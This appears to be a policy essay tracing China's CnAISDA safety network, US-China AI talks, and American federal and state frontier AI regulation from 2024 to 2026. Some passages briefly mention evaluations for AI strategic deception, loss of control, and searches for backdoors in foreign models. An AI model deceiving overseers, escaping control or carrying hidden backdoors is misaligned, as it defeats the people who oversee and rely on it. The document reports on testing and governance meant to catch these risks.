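The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in public in June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later the Third Plenum, where the Party leadership sets out its economic and social plans for the next five years, called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. Many observers expected an institute to follow. Singer and colleagues are more careful, because the decision did not specify the risks and the official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, though it also placed AI among serious public dangers such as pandemics.

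Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and websites presented as those of China's safety institute appeared. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September, at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Meinhardt and Webster found an anonymous website from the same month with that name in Chinese. Zeng later led a safety institute for the city of Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written before the launch, noted that several government-linked bodies were already doing similar work and that a single official counterpart was still plausible.

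CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation, which kept a low profile at the summit, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. CnAISDA's Chinese name is the same as the one on Zeng's slide. As a network, CnAISDA could include the former rivals, and Zeng became one of its leading experts.

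### The launch document and the name

At the event, CnAISDA presented a six-point document proposing a system of global governance with the United Nations at the centre and safety institutes sharing what they learn. It also called for cooperation against terrorist and criminal use of AI, and for help to countries with less developed AI. Its most striking proposal, which went much further than the official Paris statement, was for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

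The Chinese version is a little weaker. It also mentions red lines and existential risk, but it asks only for early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds.

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". Chinese policy documents call for equal emphasis on the two, so either order is defensible. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order appeals to foreigners who care about safety, while the Chinese order reassures a domestic audience whose first concern is growth. The English name also uses "association" where the Chinese uses "network", possibly to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States first chaired and which did not initially include China.

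In an article for the *South China Morning Post*, Fu urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful systems could end in catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her argument is serious, and it also suits China, whose leading developers give their models away.

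### Can safety ideas spread without treaties?

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's history suggests an alternative to a treaty, which many people who worry about AI want. Local experts adapt an idea from abroad to their country's interests, and the government adopts it without having promised anything to a rival. The Chinese AI Safety Commitments are a second example. They think this route may prove more resilient than international frameworks that try to reconcile conflicting priorities, and conclude that foreigners should worry less about formal structures and do more to help shared technical concerns enter Chinese policy.

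CnAISDA certainly borrowed ideas from abroad. The evaluation, research and standard-setting that its document attributes to safety institutes are close to the three functions that the British institute announced in 2023. But much of this borrowing came about through formal diplomacy. The British government invited China to Bletchley despite strong objections, and governments used the meeting to unveil the institutes that the Chinese experts wanted to match. Some of the concern also originated in China, since the 2021 norms are older than any safety institute. And there is no treaty on frontier AI to compare with the informal route, so one case cannot show that the informal route is more resilient.

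The paper also contains a rival explanation. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Meinhardt and Webster had the same impression, and described CnAISDA as a way for China to join discussions from which it had been missing. The English-only website, the launch in Paris and the lack of any power over Chinese developers fit this explanation.

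Both explanations can be true, because they are about different people. Yao and Zeng have warned of extinction too often, and to too many audiences, to be pretending. The government may have wanted only a representative. If so, safety ideas will spread only as far as they serve the government's other aims. Beijing gives up almost nothing by having an organisation that attends meetings, but it would give up a good deal if that organisation could delay the release of a Chinese model.

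MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that works on extinction risk, collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The memo also lists CnAISDA, but dates its founding four months late. Such statements cannot settle the question, because a government that only wanted a role in international talks would say most of the same things. Funding, compulsory tests and legal powers would be better evidence.

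### The Shanghai test

Singer and colleagues proposed using the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as a test. They would look at how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

Premier Li Qiang announced support for a new World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference. CnAISDA held well-attended panels with foreign experts on subjects such as technical verification (ways to check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI) and the risks from AI agents. It also reissued the Chinese company commitments under its own name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks.

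Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, took the most substantial step. With Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, it published a framework for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese evaluators had previously done little on risks such as strategic deception. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that the British institute had developed. This is better evidence for the spread of ideas than CnAISDA itself, because a Chinese laboratory adopted a working method as well as a type of organisation.

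Overall, though, the result was disappointing. The new commitments were voluntary and came from companies, and Li's main initiative focused on spreading AI's benefits. In October, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that frontier safety remained secondary to growth and that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action. It still had no staff, no budget and no website in Chinese.

### CnAISDA in 2026

A year later Xi Jinping gave the conference's opening address for the first time in its nine years. He promised laws and standards to keep AI safe and controllable. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society report on the conference, called Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, has usually referred to social stability in this context, and Triolo thought its meaning was beginning to widen.

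But Beijing put its largest diplomatic effort into Li's organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It was founded that week with 29 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It is based in Shanghai, and no major Western democracy is a member. Its program is mostly training and infrastructure for developing countries. This fits the view that Beijing values AI diplomacy chiefly for the influence it brings.

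CnAISDA's own event, on July 18, was a closed-door evening discussion with more than 70 participants, including foreign science officials and delegates from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests. Other speakers introduced benchmarks and a scale for rating the maturity of safety measures. One discussion topic was what role safety institutes should have, which CnAISDA had evidently not settled for itself. The account comes from one of the hosts, so it doesn't mention disagreements.

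Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory is building the tools to test frontier models, while groups in Beijing decide which risks to test for and why. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

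The network lacks authority. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has a legal right to examine another company's model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up swiftly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Third Plenum had asked for something similar more than two years earlier, so his call suggests that the work is far from complete. The experts have won the argument that frontier risks deserve attention, but they do not yet have an institution that can stop a release.

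### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues saw little chance that CnAISDA would find an American partner. The Trump administration preferred to talk about opportunity, the future of America's own safety institute was uncertain, and members of Congress wanted to restrict joint research. In March the Commerce Department had put BAAI on its Entity List, which cuts foreign organisations off from American technology. The list makes people cautious about talking to those organisations, though it does not forbid it. Britain and Singapore seemed more likely partners because they had already approached or worked with Chinese organisations.

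On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argued that talks had a better chance than in 2024. New American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, which gave both governments something specific to fear. The two leaders agreed to set up an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was able to hold talks "because we are in the lead", a remark that the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) took as evidence of an unequal relationship.

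In July, Sheehan (2026) based his advice for this dialogue on the paper's idea of parallel development in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He expects each country to act on safety for its own reasons and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. He argues that the talks should help both sides test for dangerous abilities and see what the other is doing, since leaders who don't know will assume that their rival is taking no precautions. He would share a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. But he would walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for chips, because half-hearted measures would not work. He concedes that this approach may not be enough.

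Several Chinese participants in Shanghai that month had already made the connection with chips, telling Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society report, that laboratories short of computing power would cut corners on safety. Several also favoured, without prompting, an international safety-testing standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. So there is some support in China for the formal structures that Singer and colleagues had advised foreigners to worry about less.

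The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned before the September talks that nobody should expect a treaty, but urged both sides to discuss loss of control and the speed of AI development. At the end of Xi's visit to the United States that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to report. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the same agreement by China's state news agency Xinhua, uses the term AI throughout.

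The paper was therefore too pessimistic about the two governments, though its doubts about CnAISDA as the channel between them look sound. Bessent led the American side, and neither announcement mentions CnAISDA. Its members can still supply expertise, and Americans attended its event in July. But alarm about what the newest models could do probably did more than any institution to bring the governments together.

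Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would extend Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

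## The Trump administration's change of course and AI as a security matter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal policy on frontier AI rested mainly on *Executive Order 14110*, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. It described AI as full of promise, but listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among the risks of irresponsible use. Its strictest provision applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any model released by then had used. These companies had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and what their red-teaming had found.

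*House Document 118-75*, Biden's message to Congress about the order, mentions further record-keeping and reporting on foreigners who used American cloud services. The French AI commission suspected this requirement of assisting economic espionage. Federal agencies had to write guidelines for testing AI, appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of the systems they used, but the order gave no official the power to stop the release of an AI system.

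Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, within hours of taking office. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which placed no duties on developers. It directed his advisers to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers no longer had to report their test results, so what the government learned about an unreleased model now depended mainly on what its developer chose to share.

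### The AI diffusion rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration had also published the AI diffusion rule. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) explained the rule the same day. Selling AI chips abroad earns money for American companies and draws countries away from Chinese suppliers, but it also puts the means of building powerful AI in places that Washington doesn't fully trust.

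The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo remained cut off. Each country in the large middle group, which included India, Israel and Poland, could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if it reached an agreement with Washington. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres in these countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one of these countries.

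Biden's officials wanted to avoid negotiating every sale separately after spending months on a deal in which G42, an Emirati technology company, removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments in exchange for Nvidia chips. Oracle and Nvidia lobbied hard against the rule. The industry argued that countries in the middle group would buy from China instead, and the officials answered that China could not meet its own demand for advanced chips and had few to export. Winter-Levy thought the concept largely sound but warned that such a complicated rule would need competent administration. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* rejected the concept, calling it "a centrally planned global computing economy" in which a few privileged companies would grow close to their regulators.

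On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticises the rule for burdening companies and offending dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier, and promises a replacement.

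Five days earlier, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) had made part of the same objection in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. They proposed moving Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU into the favoured group and giving India a higher limit. But they wanted to keep the tiers, and to cut the number of chips a company in the middle group could buy without a licence from about 1,700 a year to about 300, because a determined buyer could set up several shell companies and collect a large number.

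They also argued against the alternatives. If the United States kept nearly all chips at home, American companies would lose their foreign markets and access to electricity in Canada, Norway and Australia. Japan and the Netherlands might also stop cooperating on controls over chip-making equipment. Bargaining with each country separately would overwhelm the officials responsible. And if Washington tightened controls only where it had found smuggling, the smugglers would move elsewhere.

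The licensing rule of November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other places is the sort of piecemeal control they expected. It came a year and a half after the repeal, so smuggling did remain a problem. But the diffusion rule never operated, so nobody can say whether it would have done better, or how much it would have reduced sales and goodwill.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

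The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order, but its future was uncertain for months. Singer and colleagues noted in their CnAISDA paper that the institute's founding director had resigned soon after the presidency changed. The United States had committed $11 million to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but $3.8 million of it was to come through the Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled.

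On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." Yet CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries, search foreign systems for backdoors, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

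Singer and colleagues were cautiously optimistic because many core functions remained. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie also described the change as continuing the institute's mission. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) instead saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

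The list of duties supports both readings. CAISI kept the institute's most useful work, which was testing models. But the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that tests can already reveal, and it is hard to demonstrate in advance that people might lose control of a future system. An early result of the new duties was CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models, which appeared that September.

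### What the AI Action Plan dropped and kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America (2025), in three parts: faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power plants, and international diplomacy and security. The plan has no legal force of its own, so its effect depends on what agencies do with it.

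Much of what the plan drops concerns social harms. The plan directs the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Federal agencies may buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The Federal Trade Commission is to review investigations begun under Biden to see whether they burden innovation, and states with burdensome AI laws may lose federal money.

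The plan keeps much of the work on severe risks. The full text, published by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It notes that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and proposes a research program on control and interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings). It also proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. It is stricter on biology than one might expect of a deregulatory document. Research institutions with federal funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on assurances.

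Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* found considerable continuity with Biden's policies, including the wish to build data centres quickly and use more AI in government. Winter-Levy apparently wrote it, since the writer mentions joint work with Phillips-Robins. The assessment noted that the plan avoids the word "safety" but welcomed its testing and biosecurity measures. It doubted that the government had the staff for them, because the administration's job cuts had often fallen on recent hires, who tend to be younger and more familiar with technology. It also criticised the plan for omitting immigration, since about half of AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad.

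The assessment also found a conflict over chips. The plan calls for denying advanced computing power to adversaries, but a week earlier the administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The day after publication, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in three months. The later decision to sell the H200 moved policy further from the plan.

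### The case for speed

In the plan's introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They expect AI to help discover drugs, materials and sources of energy, so delay does harm even if no rival gains from it. According to the plan, allies will turn to rivals of the United States if it does not supply them. Bailey (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, reports that Sacks compared the moment to Kennedy's announcement of the space race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction".

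This is a serious argument, especially after R1 showed how small the American lead could be. But deregulation solves only part of the problem the plan describes. The plan lists distrust, a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and complicated regulation among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations are slow to adopt AI. Well-designed rules could reduce distrust and provide clearer standards.

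Moving fast also leaves less time to notice new dangers. Two weeks before Trump took office, Karnofsky (2025) argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. On an image-recognition test introduced in 2010, AI took about five years to do better than people. On GPQA, a set of science questions that skilled non-experts mostly get wrong even with web access, it took only months. Four months after GPQA was published, a model scored 59.5 percent, compared with 65 percent for experts, and less than three months later OpenAI's o1 was clearly ahead of the experts.

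Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, conceded that benchmarks exaggerate progress in some ways. Researchers may choose tasks that are hard but not impossible for current systems, which makes quick progress likely. The human score on the image test also came from only two people. But companies were finding more practical uses for AI too, which flaws in the tests could not explain.

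Karnofsky argued that it is hard to write rules for dangers that do not exist yet, but that if governments wait until they fully understand a danger, the risk of catastrophe may already be too high. As one solution, he had proposed the "if-then commitment", a promise to adopt a particular safeguard if a model develops a particular ability. This partly answers the administration's objection to regulation, because such a promise requires little until the ability appears. The red lines in the Seoul Commitments follow the same logic.

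### Would a lead bring dominance?

The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In the January interview by Sheehan and Winter-Levy, Winter-Levy predicted that R1 would make the administration more eager for deregulation, investment and energy projects, as it apparently did. He also doubted that either the United States or China could keep a monopoly on extremely powerful AI, and wanted governments to start considering how several powers could have such systems and coexist peacefully. The Chinese model Kimi K3's benchmark win in 2026 fits his doubt about a monopoly.

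Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article that even a large lead in AI might give a country less power than its leaders hope. They explained the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. As long as China has that ability, the United States cannot force it to give way on its most important interests, however good American AI becomes. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that control them, or build defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

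Even with AI, an attacker would struggle to find every submarine. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, but seawater blocks most radar, the oceans are vast and increasingly noisy, and the defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine would fail. A president would also have to trust that the AI system had found every weapon, with no way to test this beforehand.

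Winter-Levy acknowledged that the US Navy had been good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, so periods of weakness do occur. Lalwani added that a very sudden leap in AI could change the conclusion. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead could let one power disarm another. The disagreement depends largely on whether the weaker side would have time to respond. If AI improves over years, the weaker side can build decoys and quieter submarines, but it may not have time to do so if one country gains an enormous lead within months.

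Their argument weakens the case for racing to achieve dominance, but not the administration's commercial reasons for speed. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises their further warning that even if deterrence survives, AI could cause arms races and leave leaders dangerously little time to decide.

### State laws

While the federal government was removing AI requirements, some states were adding their own. In June 2025 Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing a stricter safety bill. The report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents.

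That September, Newsom signed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law made the central promise of the Seoul Commitments a legal duty in the state where most leading American AI companies are based. New York followed with a similar law in December. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote about both laws for Carnegie.

Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws shortly before the Action Plan appeared, and the plan itself leaves states free to pass "prudent" ones. The administration was less accommodating by December, when the White House (2025) issued an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard overriding conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order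 only began a legal contest.

### The return of federal oversight in 2026

The federal government's position changed in June 2026, after the newest American models had proved good at finding software flaws. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, but the administration abandoned it after companies complained, according to Defense One (2026). The final order forbids agencies to require a licence or approval for AI products. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's.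 Karnofsky's worry was justified here, because the government acted only once the danger was visible.

On September 29 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). On December 3 the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

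The 2025 change of course has lasted in one important way, in that the administration still relies on voluntary promises. But Trump, who revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, now wants companies to hire outside auditors, which the order did not require. If a company breaks its promise, the government has less to enforce than it had in 2024, when developers of the largest models had to report their test results.

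Congress may change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and leave stronger state laws in force. They would also let the government block a dangerous model, a power it did not have even under Biden. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.
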